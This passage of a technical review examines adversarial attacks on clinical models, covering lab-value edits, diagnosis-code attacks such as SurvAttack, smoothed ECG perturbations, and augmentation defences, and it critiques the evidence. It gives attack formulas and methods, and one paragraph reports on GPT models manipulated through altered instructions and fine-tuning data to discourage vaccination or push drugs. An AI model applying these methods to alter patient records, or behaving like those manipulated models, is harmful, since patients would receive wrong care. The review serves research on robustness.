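| Creatinine | 0.46 (5) | 1.95 (1) |
| Lactate | 0.08 (16) | 0.72 (3) |
| Temperature | 0.05 (18) | 0.04 (19) |

Most of the top-ranked variables are laboratory values. Heart rate, the highest-ranked vital sign in the first direction, came seventh. The order of the top five in that direction is uncertain, because their scores span 0.18 and each has a spread of 0.12 to 0.15 across the five networks. Creatinine's lead in the reverse direction is clearer, though its score has a spread of 0.46.

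The score is flawed because it uses the largest change in any patient, so a single unusual record can raise it. A large change can also mean that the network was hard to attack. The scores of all 19 variables add up to 5.0 for the easier direction and 9.1 for the harder one, so a high total evidently does not mean that the attack was easy.

Sun and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the scores to decide how often to repeat a blood test, with more repeats for variables where a small error could flip the prediction. This would be reasonable if the hospital relied on that network, but the scores describe how one trained network responds to variables such as sodium, and a different architecture could produce another ranking. It is somewhat reassuring that the five networks gave similar rankings, but they shared one design and much of their training data. *Susceptible temporal patterns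 discovery*, a later study that also uses MIMIC-III, looks for susceptible patterns over time instead of single entries, and reports that exploiting this temporal structure makes the attack more effective.

### Is 0.15 of a variable's range a small change?

The paper doesn't list the range of each variable, but its data preparation limits how wide that range can be. Sun and colleagues replaced outliers, which they defined as values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile or above the third (the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values). The remaining values span at most four interquartile ranges, so a change of 0.15 is at most 0.6 interquartile ranges.

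What this means at the bedside depends on the variable. Some plausible quartiles for an intensive care unit give a rough idea:

- Suppose the middle half of sodium values runs from 136 to 142 mmol/L. A change of 0.15 is then up to 3.6 mmol/L. This is several times the error of a typical assay, but few doctors would be alarmed to see sodium drift from 140 to 136.4.
- Suppose the middle half of oxygen saturations runs from 95% to 99%. Since saturation can't exceed 100%, the range is about 11 points and the change about 1.7 points, which is within the error of an ordinary finger sensor.
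- Suppose the middle half of creatinine values runs from 0.7 to 1.5 mg/dL. The change is then about 0.4 mg/dL. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury on a rise of 0.3 mg/dL within two days, so an edit of this size could create or hide a diagnosis.

Some of the edits that reach the limit are therefore not clinically small, and the attack relied most on creatinine when it made dying patients look like survivors. With these quartiles, the outlier rule would also have replaced every creatinine value above 2.7 mg/dL, so the network's input would have contained few signs of severe kidney failure.

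Most of the edits were probably much smaller than the limit, since the paper reports an average change below 0.02. That average presumably covers only the changed entries, because changing 27 of 912 entries by at most 0.15 gives an average of no more than about 0.0045 over all entries. On the same assumed quartiles, 0.02 is about 0.5 mmol/L of sodium or 0.05 mg/dL of creatinine, a difference that could easily arise from repeating the test on the same sample. This suggests that a typical successful attack combined a few conspicuous edits with a larger number of negligible ones. The paper doesn't test a limit tight enough to show how many patients' predictions the negligible edits could flip on their own.

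### Diagnosis and medication codes

Many risk models use the diagnosis, drug and procedure codes that hospitals record at each visit. A visit is an unordered set of codes, each either present or absent. FGSM and PGD do not carry over directly, because they would make fractional changes, such as setting the code for a heart attack to 0.05. Rounding to the nearest valid value would undo the change. The attacker has to add, remove or swap whole codes, which makes the search combinatorial. There are more than seven billion ways to choose 11 codes from a record of 44, before the attacker decides what to do with each.

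*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced LAVA, a white-box attack that tries to change a model's prediction with a minimal number of edits that are unlikely to be noticed. It narrows the search by scoring how strongly each code affects the prediction, and combines this score with an attention mechanism, which assigns weights to different parts of the record. Against models that also use attention, LAVA lowered the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) from 0.5 to 0.08. AUPR summarises what share of flagged patients really have the outcome as the model flags more patients. A random ranking scores about as high as the share of all patients with the outcome, so 0.08 could be close to or worse than random, depending on how common the outcome is.

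An attacker without access to a model's parameters can still attack it effectively by querying it. *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a black-box attack that takes account of the order of visits. The attack uses reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error, and scores based on the model's outputs to choose which positions in the record to change and which codes to put there. The 2021 preprint of *MedAttacker* reports a higher average success rate than earlier black-box methods on three healthcare datasets. On a dementia dataset, it also did better than LAVA, a white-box method with full access to the model. LAVA was evidently not finding the worst case, so its success rate on that dataset understated how fragile the model was.

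In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) attacked survival models, which estimate the time until an event. The event was acute kidney injury, and the data covered 77,809 patients of a university medical centre. Only 16% of them had the injury during the observation period. The others are "censored", meaning that nobody knows whether or when they had it later. Survival models are usually scored by the concordance index (c-index), the chance that the model correctly predicts which of two patients has the event first, when the true order is known. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

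For every possible edit $e$, the attack computes

$$h(e) = \Delta F(e)\cdot \exp\big(\lambda\, s(e)\big),$$

where $\Delta F$ is the change in the predicted survival time and $s$ measures how similar the edited record is to the original. The similarity comes from a separate neural network that converts each record into a vector. The attack tries the edits with the highest scores first and keeps those that move the prediction the right way. It stops when it reaches the target or when the similarity falls below 0.90. A code can only enter the record if it belongs to the same group in the medical classification as a code that is already there, and if the two often occur together. The second condition rules out, for instance, giving a patient with type 2 diabetes a code for type 1. One attack took about 18 seconds per patient.

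Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues tested the attack on 3,549 patients and four neural survival models. One of these, CoxCC, had a c-index of 0.71 before the attack, 0.64 after randomly chosen edits and 0.08 after the attack. All four models ended between 0.06 and 0.08. DeepSurv fell furthest, from 0.69 to 0.06. (The paper calls this a reduction of 63.56%, but the figure is in percentage points, and in relative terms the loss is about 92%.)

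These scores are so low partly because the attacker knew the patients' true outcomes. Reversing CoxCC's entire ranking, which requires only its predictions, would give a c-index of 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. To reach 0.08, the attacker has to know which patients will develop kidney injury, and the attack uses this information to choose which way to push each patient's prediction. When the researchers restricted the test to patients who all had the event, CoxCC fell only from 0.55 to 0.46 and DeepSurv from 0.55 to 0.41. The attack is black-box with respect to the model, but it assumes an attacker who knows more about the patients than any real user of the model would. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an attacker might know from early medical judgement which patients are urgent, which is possible for some patients but hardly for a whole hospital population.

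Some of the edits were substantial. In a case study, the attack lowered a patient's predicted survival time from 6.0 to 4.3, against a true value of 6.9, by adding five codes, replacing four and removing two. These 11 edits equal a quarter of the record's 44 codes, yet the similarity network gave the original and edited records a similarity score of 0.96. Across all the attacks, the method added heart attack more often than any other diagnosis, in 12.4% of cases. Sun and colleagues had warned against this kind of edit because it gives the patient a new disease, and a model arguably should change its estimate of kidney risk when a heart attack is recorded. No clinicians judged the edited records, so it is hard to say how many of the successful attacks expose a model error and how many describe a different patient.

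### Electrocardiograms

With ECGs, researchers can show the altered input to a cardiologist and ask for a diagnosis. Han, Hu and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), a preprint whose journal version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. They used 8,528 single-lead recordings from a public 2017 competition, each between 9 and about 60 seconds long. Their 13-layer convolutional network classified recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms or noise, with 88% accuracy on the test recordings.

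Standard PGD fooled this network but left visible artefacts. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves each sample up or down by a full step, regardless of the neighbouring samples. After 20 steps of size 1 with a budget of 10, a sample whose gradient has kept the same sign reaches the limit of +10 or −10. The perturbation then looks like a square wave jumping between these two levels, a shape the heart does not produce.

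To avoid this, Han and colleagues searched among smooth perturbations only. They wrote the altered trace as

$$x'(\theta) = x + \frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\theta * K_i,$$

where $*$ denotes convolution and each $K_i$ is a bell-shaped set of weights that replaces every value of $\theta$ by an average over its neighbours. The five sets span 5 to 19 samples, or about 17 to 63 milliseconds at the 300 samples per second of these recordings. They then ran PGD on $\theta$ rather than on the trace. Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation would be simpler, but it could average away the rapid changes of sign that had fooled the network. By putting the smoothing inside the search, they obtained perturbations that work because of their smooth shape. Since the weights in each set add up to 1, the smoothed perturbation also stays within the original budget.

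The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists, one of them in cardiac electrophysiology, looked at 250 pairs of original and altered traces. On average, they judged that 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class. This is evidence that the altered traces still showed the same condition and that the model was wrong. The equivalent evidence for hospital records is much weaker.

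The specialists also tried to pick out the altered trace in 100 pairs. They were right 95% of the time with standard PGD and 62% with the smoothed attack. The preprint describes the smoothed traces as indistinguishable from the originals, which slightly overstates the result. Guessing would give 50% on average and would rarely produce the heart-rhythm specialist's score of 65 out of 100, though the other specialist's 59 could more easily be luck. So a careful expert who knows that one of two traces is fake may have a small advantage, but in practice nobody has the original trace to compare.

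Han and colleagues also tested whether such perturbations are isolated. They made 1,000 versions of one successful example by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them. Across the test set, it still misclassified 87.6% of the successful examples after noise was added. Joining the left half of one altered trace to the right half of another where the two crossed also produced errors. The errors therefore fill whole regions around the original trace. The experiment started from traces that an attack had already moved into such a region, so it doesn't show that random noise would move an unaltered recording there.

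### Measuring whether two traces look alike

In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) used recordings from the same competition but attacked a 34-layer network and asked which measure of perturbation size best matches human perception. They argue that $L_p$ norms suit images better than ECG traces, because people compare the overall shape of two curves and notice a few small spikes on a smooth line even when their norm is tiny.

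Dynamic time warping would be a natural alternative, but it is slow. A version that works with gradients took 12.28 seconds per iteration, against 0.05 seconds for the $L_2$ norm, and an attack needs hundreds of iterations. Chen and colleagues therefore measured smoothness, as the variance of the differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \mathrm{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1}).$$

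Two perturbations can have the same $L_\infty$ norm of 0.1 but differ greatly in smoothness. If the first alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 at every sample, the differences between consecutive samples are ±0.2 and their variance is 0.04. If the second is a slow wave with one cycle per second, its largest difference at 300 samples per second is about 0.002, and the variance is around 18,000 times smaller. However, the smoothness measure does not limit the size of a perturbation. Adding any constant or straight slope to the whole trace scores zero. Partly for this reason, the researchers also tried combining smoothness with the $L_2$ norm.

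Chen and colleagues aimed each attack at a specific wrong class and covered all 12 combinations of true and target class. With the $L_2$ norm, 95% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the combination, and with the combined measure all of them did. These rates don't show that the 34-layer network is weaker than the one that Han and colleagues attacked with 74% success, because Han's group set a fixed limit on the size of the change, whereas Chen's group looked for the smallest change that works and set no upper limit. Nearly every attack of this kind succeeds without a limit, so the size of the change it needs is more informative than the success rate.

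In one perception test, 57 online workers without medical training saw an original trace and two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. A majority chose the smooth perturbation over the $L_2$ one in 81% of 600 comparisons. In another test, three cardiologists diagnosed a shuffled set of 48 original and altered traces. They gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original, including the $L_2$ versions, which had small, physiologically implausible peaks.

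A perturbation can be visible without changing the diagnosis, so invisibility and an unchanged diagnosis are separate standards. The cardiologists attributed the irregularities they noticed to instrument noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that the experts judge rhythm mainly by the intervals between the tall peaks, while most of the changes fell in the valleys. Han's group similarly argues that humans rely on coarse, biologically meaningful features, and proposes that training networks to prefer such features would make them more robust.

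In a second set of attacks, Chen and colleagues no longer assumed that the attacker could edit the stored recording. They computed a perturbation from one known ECG, passed it through the filters that ECG devices use, shifted it in time by a random amount and added it to 100 other recordings of the same class. The success rate exceeded 97% for every combination of classes. An attacker can therefore use one precomputed signal to mislead the network about many patients, without knowing when each recording starts. The success rate usually fell sharply when the perturbation covered only a short part of the trace. To work on unseen recordings, the perturbations needed a minimum size as well as a maximum. These attacks were simulated on stored data. The perception tests covered only the first set of attacks, so we don't know how these traces would look to a cardiologist.

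### Newer architectures

All the networks attacked in these experiments proved vulnerable, including recurrent, attention-based and convolutional designs and several kinds of survival model. The studies used different data, budgets and definitions of success, so their results can't be used to rank the designs. The review by Chang and colleagues cites a comparison on pathology slides in which vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were more robust than convolutional networks. That result may not hold for ECGs or laboratory values.

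Foundation models are large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Chang and colleagues tested whether such training made BiomedCLIP, a model trained on 15 million pairs of biomedical images and captions, more robust. They took 100 images that it classified correctly and allowed PGD to change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Only 5% of the predictions were unchanged, compared with 32% when the attack had to produce a particular wrong answer. The task was easy by medical standards, since it consisted largely of telling apart chest X-rays, brain scans and types of tissue slide. Large-scale training evidently did not make BiomedCLIP robust here, though the experiment covered only images and a single model.

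The smoothed PGD attack applies to an ECG foundation model without modification, because the model has an input gradient like any other network. Attacks such as *SurvAttack*, which only need a model's outputs, can also be used against a transformer that reads hospital codes. Only experiments can show how large a change these attacks require. Attackers may benefit if many hospitals adapt the same published model, because anyone can download it, which brings a black-box attack on a hospital's private system closer to a white-box one.

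*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* tested attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer models, using 1,200 patient notes from MIMIC-III. The attacks altered either the hidden instructions that accompany each query or the data used to adapt the model, to make it discourage vaccination, promote a particular drug or order unnecessary tests. Because such attacks can leave the patient's data unchanged, they can't be measured by smoothness or the number of edited entries, and a defence that makes a model stable under small changes to the record would not stop them.

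### From success rates to harm

One successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, even if the attack is unlikely. The chance that a patient is harmed depends on quantities that none of these experiments measured.

The risk from deliberate attacks depends partly on how often somebody has both the access and a reason to prefer a subtle perturbation to a cruder fraud. Anyone who can edit a stored ECG could instead replace it with another person's. Chen and colleagues answer that an ECG is almost as individual as a fingerprint, so a hospital could catch the swap by comparing the trace with the patient's earlier ones, whereas an adversarial perturbation preserves the individual pattern. This argument is sound, but it applies only where somebody runs the check. An attack also causes harm only if people act on the wrong output. Specialists who looked at the altered traces mostly got the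 diagnosis right, so the danger is greatest where no one looks at the trace, such as when a consumer watch wrongly reports a normal rhythm.

An attack's success rate can be a badly misleading guide to how often accidental errors would change a prediction. Suppose a patient's prediction flips after 27 edits that contribute equally, and that measurement errors of the same size instead affect the same 27 entries, each in a random direction. If the flip requires the full effect of all 27 edits, the errors will cause it about once in 134 million cases. If the patient is closer to the decision boundary and a third of that effect is enough, at least 18 of the 27 errors must push the prediction toward the flip, which happens about 6% of the time. An attack with a budget of 27 edits succeeds against both patients, so both count equally toward the success rate. Researchers could distinguish such patients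 by reporting the smallest successful change for each one.

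## Augmentation tested on intensive-care records

Hospital records depend partly on how staff organise their work. *Temporal-Clustering Invariance in Irregular Healthcare Time Series* (Bahadori and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a patient who has several procedures during one emergency hospital visit, which her record shows as one event. At a smaller clinic, she might have had only some of them that day and the rest later somewhere else, and her record would show two events although her illness is the same. Bahadori and Lipton argue that such differences should rarely change a prediction, and they designed an augmentation that trains networks to ignore them. They also ran an attack on a network trained this way, which very few other researchers seem to have done for any augmentation of hospital records.

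They treat the invariance as approximate, because frequent visits can be a sign of severe illness. Each event therefore carries a count of the original events it contains, so a network can still learn from how often staff saw the patient.

### How event merging works

For a record with $T$ events, the algorithm first draws a merging rate $p$ at random between 0 and an upper limit. It then picks $\lceil pT\rceil$ of the $T-1$ gaps between events and merges the events on either side of each one. A merged event gets the average of the original times, the average of the values and the sum of the counts. In the unweighted version, every gap is equally likely. In the weighted version, the chance of picking gap $i$ first is

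$$P_i = \frac{1/\Delta_i}{\sum_j 1/\Delta_j},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is its length, so short gaps are the likeliest to disappear.

For a patient with events at hours 0, 1, 6, 7 and 20, the gaps are 1, 5, 1 and 13 hours. The weighted version picks them first with probabilities of about 0.44, 0.09, 0.44 and 0.03. With $p=0.3$, the algorithm picks two gaps. It picks both one-hour gaps about 69% of the time, compared with 17% in the unweighted version. Merging them leaves events at hours 0.5, 6.5 and 20 with counts of 2, 2 and 1. If creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at hour 0 and 1.4 at hour 1, the first merged event has a creatinine of 1.2. If the algorithm instead picks the first two gaps, which are neighbours, the events at hours 0, 1 and 6 merge into one event at about hour 2.3 with a count of 3.

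The main augmentation experiment used an upper limit of 0.5. At that setting, this five-event record loses one gap in 40% of draws, two in 40% and three in 20%, so the network trains on the same patient at several levels of detail. Bahadori and Lipton found that the weighted and unweighted versions affected performance similarly, though the weighted one produced copies closer to the original records.

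### The attack test

Bahadori and Lipton tested event merging on the MIMIC-III mortality benchmark, using a convolutional network they had deliberately made too large for the data. Such a network soon starts to memorise its training patients, so augmentation can help it substantially. They trained the network with and without merging, attacked both versions with FGSM at several strengths and measured AUROC on the perturbed records. The network trained with merging had a higher AUROC under attack.

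Two curves show the scores for $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.30, but there is no table of values. The vertical axis runs from 0 to above 0.8, which suggests that at least one network's score fell well below 0.5. FGSM uses the true outcomes, so it can reverse the ranking, as the attack on the survival models did.

The researchers clipped values to the 2nd and 98th percentiles and divided them by a standard deviation that excludes the extremes. For a bell-shaped variable, a perturbation of $\varepsilon = 0.30$ is therefore about 6.5% of the remaining range. For sodium, with the quartiles assumed earlier, this is about 1.2 mmol/L, a change that few doctors would notice. The largest edits in Sun and colleagues' attack were more than twice as large relative to the range, but they affected far fewer inputs.

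Not all of the 51 inputs for each event are measurements. They include the encoded time, the count, and coma scores written as strings of 0s and 1s. Bahadori and Lipton fill missing values with zero, and their attack formula doesn't exclude these cells. If they applied it literally, much of the perturbation consisted of small values for tests that nobody had ordered, and a hospital could undo that part by resetting the empty cells to zero. The experiment doesn't show how the two networks would compare if the attacker could change only real measurements.

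Bahadori and Lipton make conflicting claims about the result. In their introduction, they list improved robustness to adversarial perturbations as a finding. But where they describe the test, they say they intended it only as an analysis of how sensitive the networks are to their inputs, not as a demonstration of robustness to attacks. In the conference version, Bahadori and Lipton (2020) label the plot "Input Sensitivity Analysis" and keep both statements. The evidence supports only the narrower claim, because they tried no attack stronger than FGSM and tested only one oversized architecture on one task.

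### Where the gain could come from

Their explanation is that merging changes the values in a record as well as the times. Elsewhere they add that averaging should make a model less sensitive to small measurement changes. The augmentation applies only during training. At test time the network receives the attacker's record event by event, without averaging, so averaging can't filter out the attack. If merging made the network harder to fool, it must have done so by changing the function the network learned.

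Suppose two neighbouring events have values $a$ and $b$ for some variable. Merging replaces them with one event whose value is $(a+b)/2$, so all pairs with the same average become the same merged event. If merging doesn't change a network's predictions, the network must give all of these pairs the same prediction. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount then has no effect on the prediction, so the network's slopes with respect to $a$ and $b$ are equal.

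Let the slopes be $d_1$ and $d_2$ before augmentation, and suppose that training replaces both with their average. To first order, the most that an attacker can do with this pair changes from

$$\varepsilon\big(|d_1|+|d_2|\big) \quad\text{to}\quad \varepsilon\,|d_1+d_2|.$$

Event merging reduces the attacker's effect to zero if one slope is +0.05 and the other −0.05, but gives no protection if both are +0.05. It can therefore protect against perturbations that zigzag from one event to the next, but not against those that push a run of neighbouring values in the same direction. Training on calibration errors, the invariance discussed in the theory section, protects against a constant shift but not against zigzags. Even merging's protection against zigzags is partial, because a network whose output stayed exactly the same under every possible merge would respond only to each variable's average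 over the stay and lose all information about trends.

How much this helps depends on which kind of perturbation an ordinary network is more sensitive to. *Discovering Invariances in Healthcare Neural Networks* (Bahadori and Price, 2019) provides some indirect evidence from the same mortality benchmark. Bahadori and Price searched for changes to the input that leave a trained model's predictions almost the same. When they split each variable's course into its mean, a straight-line trend, a curved trend and the remainder, they found that the mean and the straight line mattered most to both an LSTM and a transformer. Merging does not change a model's response to the mean, so an attacker could still exploit that response.

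But that finding concerns real records, where rapid zigzags may be too rare to affect many predictions. An oversized network that has memorised its training patients could still respond sharply to a zigzag that no patient shows, and FGSM would exploit this. Event merging may have removed that weakness. Comparing the two networks' input gradients, and checking how often their sign flips between neighbouring events, would test this with little computation.

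Merging may have helped simply by reducing overfitting. With augmentation, the large network could train longer before its validation score began to fall. If so, stopping training earlier or adding weight decay might have given the same protection, but the attack test did not compare augmentation with either. The two curves may also start at different heights. If the augmented network already ranked unaltered patients better, part of its lead under attack existed before the attack.

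Less extreme outputs alone cannot explain the augmented network's better AUROC under attack. Networks that overfit tend to be overconfident, so augmentation might make outputs less extreme, but halving every patient's log-odds halves the gaps between patients along with the effect of the attack, which leaves AUROC under attack unchanged.

### Accuracy on unaltered records

For their main accuracy results, Bahadori and Lipton used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network similar to an LSTM but with fewer parameters. They ran each version eight times and kept the run with the best validation score. The last column shows the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR).

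| Mortality model | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, benchmark preprocessing | 0.8556 | 0.4950 |
| GRU, new preprocessing | 0.8642 | 0.5263 |
| The same with event merging | 0.8566 | 0.5240 |
| The same with random gaps and truncated records | 0.8527 | 0.5163 |
| Multi-resolution network, regular time grid | 0.8670 | 0.5392 |
| Multi-resolution network, clustered times | 0.8665 | 0.5392 |

Event merging lowered the GRU's AUROC by about 0.008. For comparison, the conference version added a more conventional augmentation that deletes variables at random and cuts off the start of the record. That augmentation lowered AUROC slightly more. The largest gain in AUPR, about 0.03, came from better preprocessing rather than augmentation.

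These differences are less certain than the paper implies. It reports standard errors of about 0.0003 for AUROC, estimated by resampling the test set 1,000 times, but with only about 400 deaths in the test set, an error near 0.01 would be more realistic. Dividing 0.01 by the square root of 1,000 gives 0.0003, so the published figure probably measures the precision of the resampling rather than the uncertainty from the small number of patients. Because all the models were tested on the same patients, comparisons between them are more precise than 0.01 suggests, but a drop of 0.008 could still be partly chance.

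Augmentation was more useful when data were scarce. With 5% of the training data, it raised the GRU's AUROC by about one percentage point. The gain grew at first as the researchers added data, then shrank as the training set approached its full size. One would expect this pattern from a method that mainly prevents overfitting. The attack test and the main accuracy results therefore describe different situations, because the attack test used an oversized convolutional network that needed regularisation, while the main results came from a GRU trained on all the data, which hardly needed it. No one tested how the augmented GRU responds to an attack, so the drop in AUROC can't be interpreted as a trade-off for robustness.

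The best model in the table, the multi-resolution network, does average its input at test time. It runs four versions of the record through the same GRU, one with the original number of time points and the others with a half, a quarter and an eighth as many, then combines the four predictions using learned weights. The idea that averaging filters perturbations could therefore apply to this model, but the FGSM test did not include it.

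The filter might not stop an informed attacker. Averaging reduces random errors, but an attacker who raises every measurement in an average by $\varepsilon$ also raises the average by $\varepsilon$. The version with the full number of time points can also be attacked in another way. Averaging might give more protection against a perturbation computed on another model, if that perturbation happened to alternate between raising and lowering the measurements.

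### Adversarial examples as augmentation

No later study appears to have repeated the event-merging test with a stronger attack or on another hospital's data. The most similar studies use attacks to produce training data and then evaluate the result by some other standard.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation*, trained logistic regressions on a mixture of original and adversarial examples from MIMIC-III. They wanted the models to transfer between patient groups, such as from men to women or from people under 60 to older people. They summarized each record as 714 features, such as the minimum, mean and skew of each variable over the whole stay and over shorter parts of it. They generated the adversarial examples in 20 small steps, within an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1. For mortality prediction, the models trained on the mixture had a higher AUROC than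 ordinary models in almost every pairing of training and test groups.

Yu and colleagues did not report these gains as resistance to attack, but for logistic regression the theory is exact enough to fill in some of the answer. One full-size FGSM step is already the strongest attack on such a model, and the 20 small steps end at the same place. With the label $y$ written as +1 or −1 and $z$ as the log-odds, the loss on the adversarial example is

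$$\log\!\big(1+\exp(-y z+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big).$$

Training on such examples therefore penalises $\|w\|_1$, which noise training barely constrains. In the one case the researchers compared, the resulting weights resembled those from training with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights (cosine similarity 0.81). These models were probably harder to attack than the ordinary ones, at least through the 714 features.

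A model protected against attacks on summary features may not be protected against changes to the record itself. An attack on summary features can raise a variable's minimum above its mean, which no set of measurements could produce. By contrast, editing a single extreme blood pressure reading changes the minimum or maximum, the mean, the standard deviation and the skew together, often by more than 0.1. The adversarial examples may also have produced the transfer gains simply by supplying regularisation, since Yu and colleagues had removed the usual penalty on large weights from their models. The reported gains are probably somewhat too large, because they tried several weightings of the adversarial examples and reported the best one for each case.

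Bahadori and Price also trained an LSTM on PGD examples. It relied less on missing-value indicators than the ordinary LSTM did, and its AUROC on unaltered records was only slightly lower, at 0.855 compared with 0.860. They wanted to learn which inputs the model ignores, so the result shows a change in what the model uses but not how often attacks succeed.

### "Robust" sepsis prediction

The word "robust" in the titles of recent papers on augmenting hospital records often refers to something other than resistance to attack. *CSRA* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents an augmentation method for "robust sepsis prediction". The study used data from 34,793 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV, each described by 63 variables at four-hour intervals. In the standard task, a model uses six time points, or about a day of history, to predict later measurements or outcomes such as septic shock and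 death within 90 days.

The method sorts the variables into nine groups, such as the respiratory and circulatory systems. It splits each group's curves into slow, medium and fast components, rescales these and adds the result back to the original. A small controller network sets the strength of this change for each patient. During training, a penalty keeps the predictions for the altered and original records close to each other. After training, the controller is no longer used and the model receives only unaltered records.

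Averaged over three types of model, AUROC rose from 0.889 without augmentation to 0.900 with it, and the squared error in predicting later measurements fell by 10%. To test robustness, Guo and colleagues shortened the history, asked for predictions further ahead and cut the training set to as little as 10% of its size. Performance fell in each case, but usually less than with competing methods. They also found improvements on data from a hospital in Zigong, China. These properties are useful in a sepsis model, since a newly arrived patient has little history. But the paper reports no adversarial attack, so it does not establish that the model resists altered laboratory values.

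The method's training objective gives little reason to expect it to improve adversarial robustness. Guo and colleagues train the controller and the prediction model to minimise the same total loss, which includes the penalty for changing the prediction. The controller can therefore lower its loss by choosing alterations that already have little effect on the prediction. Adversarial training instead searches for the alterations that most increase the model's loss.

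Sohn, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-TA*, come closer to adversarial training, although they too define robustness by time. Their model predicts septic shock from records that represent each measurement as a word-like token, such as "high systolic blood pressure". The augmentation hides the tokens that contribute most to the current prediction, and a language model trained on hospital records fills the blanks with plausible replacements. The algorithm then chooses, within a set limit, the amount of replacement that most increases the prediction model's loss, and trains the prediction model on the result.

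This is a worst-case search that uses the language model instead of a norm to keep the altered records realistic. The search is coarse because the loss determines how many tokens to replace, while the language model determines the replacements. An attacker could pick the most damaging replacement for each token, as the attacks on diagnosis codes do. Sohn and colleagues evaluated the method on predicting shock at eight intervals up to 48 hours ahead, where it did better than mixup and augmentation with generated patients. They did not test whether training on these deliberately difficult records protects the model against an attacker.

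Studies that test augmentation against an attacker may not measure adversarial robustness. *Embedding-Space Data Augmentation to Prevent Membership Inference Attacks in Clinical Time Series* (2025) concerns attackers who try to find out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. In tests on MIMIC-III and eICU, another intensive-care database, attackers did little better than guessing when the model was trained with one augmentation method that stays close to the training records. Mixup gave the most accurate forecasts but protected privacy less well than that method.

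## Augmentation tested on ECGs and other time series

Researchers have used attacks to test at least two augmentations for ECGs, in addition to event merging for hospital records. Two other studies use general collections of time series that include a few ECGs.

### GeoECG: moving beats from one class towards another

Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *GeoECG*, wanted training examples that lie between a healthy heartbeat and a diseased one. Mixup produces such examples by averaging, which works poorly for spiky signals. If the tall spike comes 0.40 seconds into one beat and 0.50 seconds into another, the average of the two beats has two half-height spikes, which no heart produces. A more natural halfway point has one full-height spike at 0.45 seconds.

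Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that can find such halfway points. It treats two shapes as piles of sand and looks for the cheapest way to move the sand of one pile so that it forms the other. For two beats $\mu$ and $\nu$, rescaled so that each has positive values and a total of 1, the cheapest cost is

$$W(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{\pi}\int |s-t|^2\,d\pi(s,t),$$

where $\pi$ is a plan that specifies how much to move from time $s$ to time $t$. This cost is a form of Wasserstein distance. For the two narrow spikes it is about 0.01, and it would be four times as large if they were twice as far apart. The $L_2$ distance would be the same in both cases, because it only registers that the spikes don't overlap.

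GeoECG solves two transport problems. The first gives the distance between each pair of beats. The second uses those distances as prices and transports a whole batch of normal beats, $P_i$, towards a batch from a disease class, $P_j$. The new examples come from the distribution $P$ that minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,W(P_i,P)+\alpha\,W(P,P_j),$$

so a small $\alpha$ keeps them near the normal beats. Because similar beats are cheap to turn into each other, each normal beat mostly moves towards diseased beats of a similar shape. The advantage over plain averaging may be smaller than the spike example suggests. Zhu and colleagues cut every recording at fixed distances on either side of the tall spike, so these spikes already line up and only the smaller waves around them can be out of step.

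The data came from PTB-XL, a public collection of ten-second ECGs with 12 leads (12 simultaneous views of the heart's voltage). The collection has a normal class and four disease classes: myocardial infarction (heart attack), changes in the part of the trace after the spike, conduction disturbance, and hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle). Cutting the recordings into individual beats produced about 77,600 beats, 37% of them normal. The classifier was a transformer with 864 inputs per beat, of which 600 were voltages and 264 summary statistics such as the maximum and the kurtosis.

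On unaltered test data, AUROC rose from 0.843 without augmentation to 0.931 with GeoECG. TaskAug, an earlier method that learns its augmentations from the data, scored 0.842. Zhu and colleagues then attacked the networks with PGD at four budgets and reported AUROC separately for each disease. Averaging their scores over the four diseases gives the following picture:

| Training data | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, PGD at $\varepsilon=0.004$ |
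|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.829 | 0.399 |
| Random oversampling | 0.805 | 0.223 |
| SMOTE | 0.780 | 0.478 |
| ADASYN | 0.806 | 0.418 |
| GeoECG | 0.941 | 0.702 |

GeoECG's lead over no augmentation is 0.11 before the attack and 0.30 under it, so a little over a third of the lead under attack was present beforehand. Random oversampling, which only repeats existing beats from the rarer classes, did much worse under attack than no augmentation. Repeating beats probably encourages the network to memorise them.

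All three competing methods balance classes. SMOTE interpolates between neighbouring examples of the same class, and ADASYN does the same but concentrates on examples that are hard to learn. None was designed to resist attacks, and the attack experiment did not include mixup, random noise or adversarial training. The experiment therefore can't show whether the benefit came from optimal transport or just from adding new diseased beats close to the normal ones.

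Zhu and colleagues also label the new beats differently in their theory than in their experiment. In the theory, a normal beat that has moved slightly towards infarction keeps the label "normal", much as in adversarial training, which pushes the decision boundary away from normal beats. In the experiment, they labelled such beats as the disease, which pulls the boundary towards normal beats. The experiment's labelling should make it harder to disguise an infarction as a normal beat and easier to disguise a normal beat as an infarction. AUROC combines the two kinds of error, so the published scores don't show whether attacks on healthy patients became more successful.

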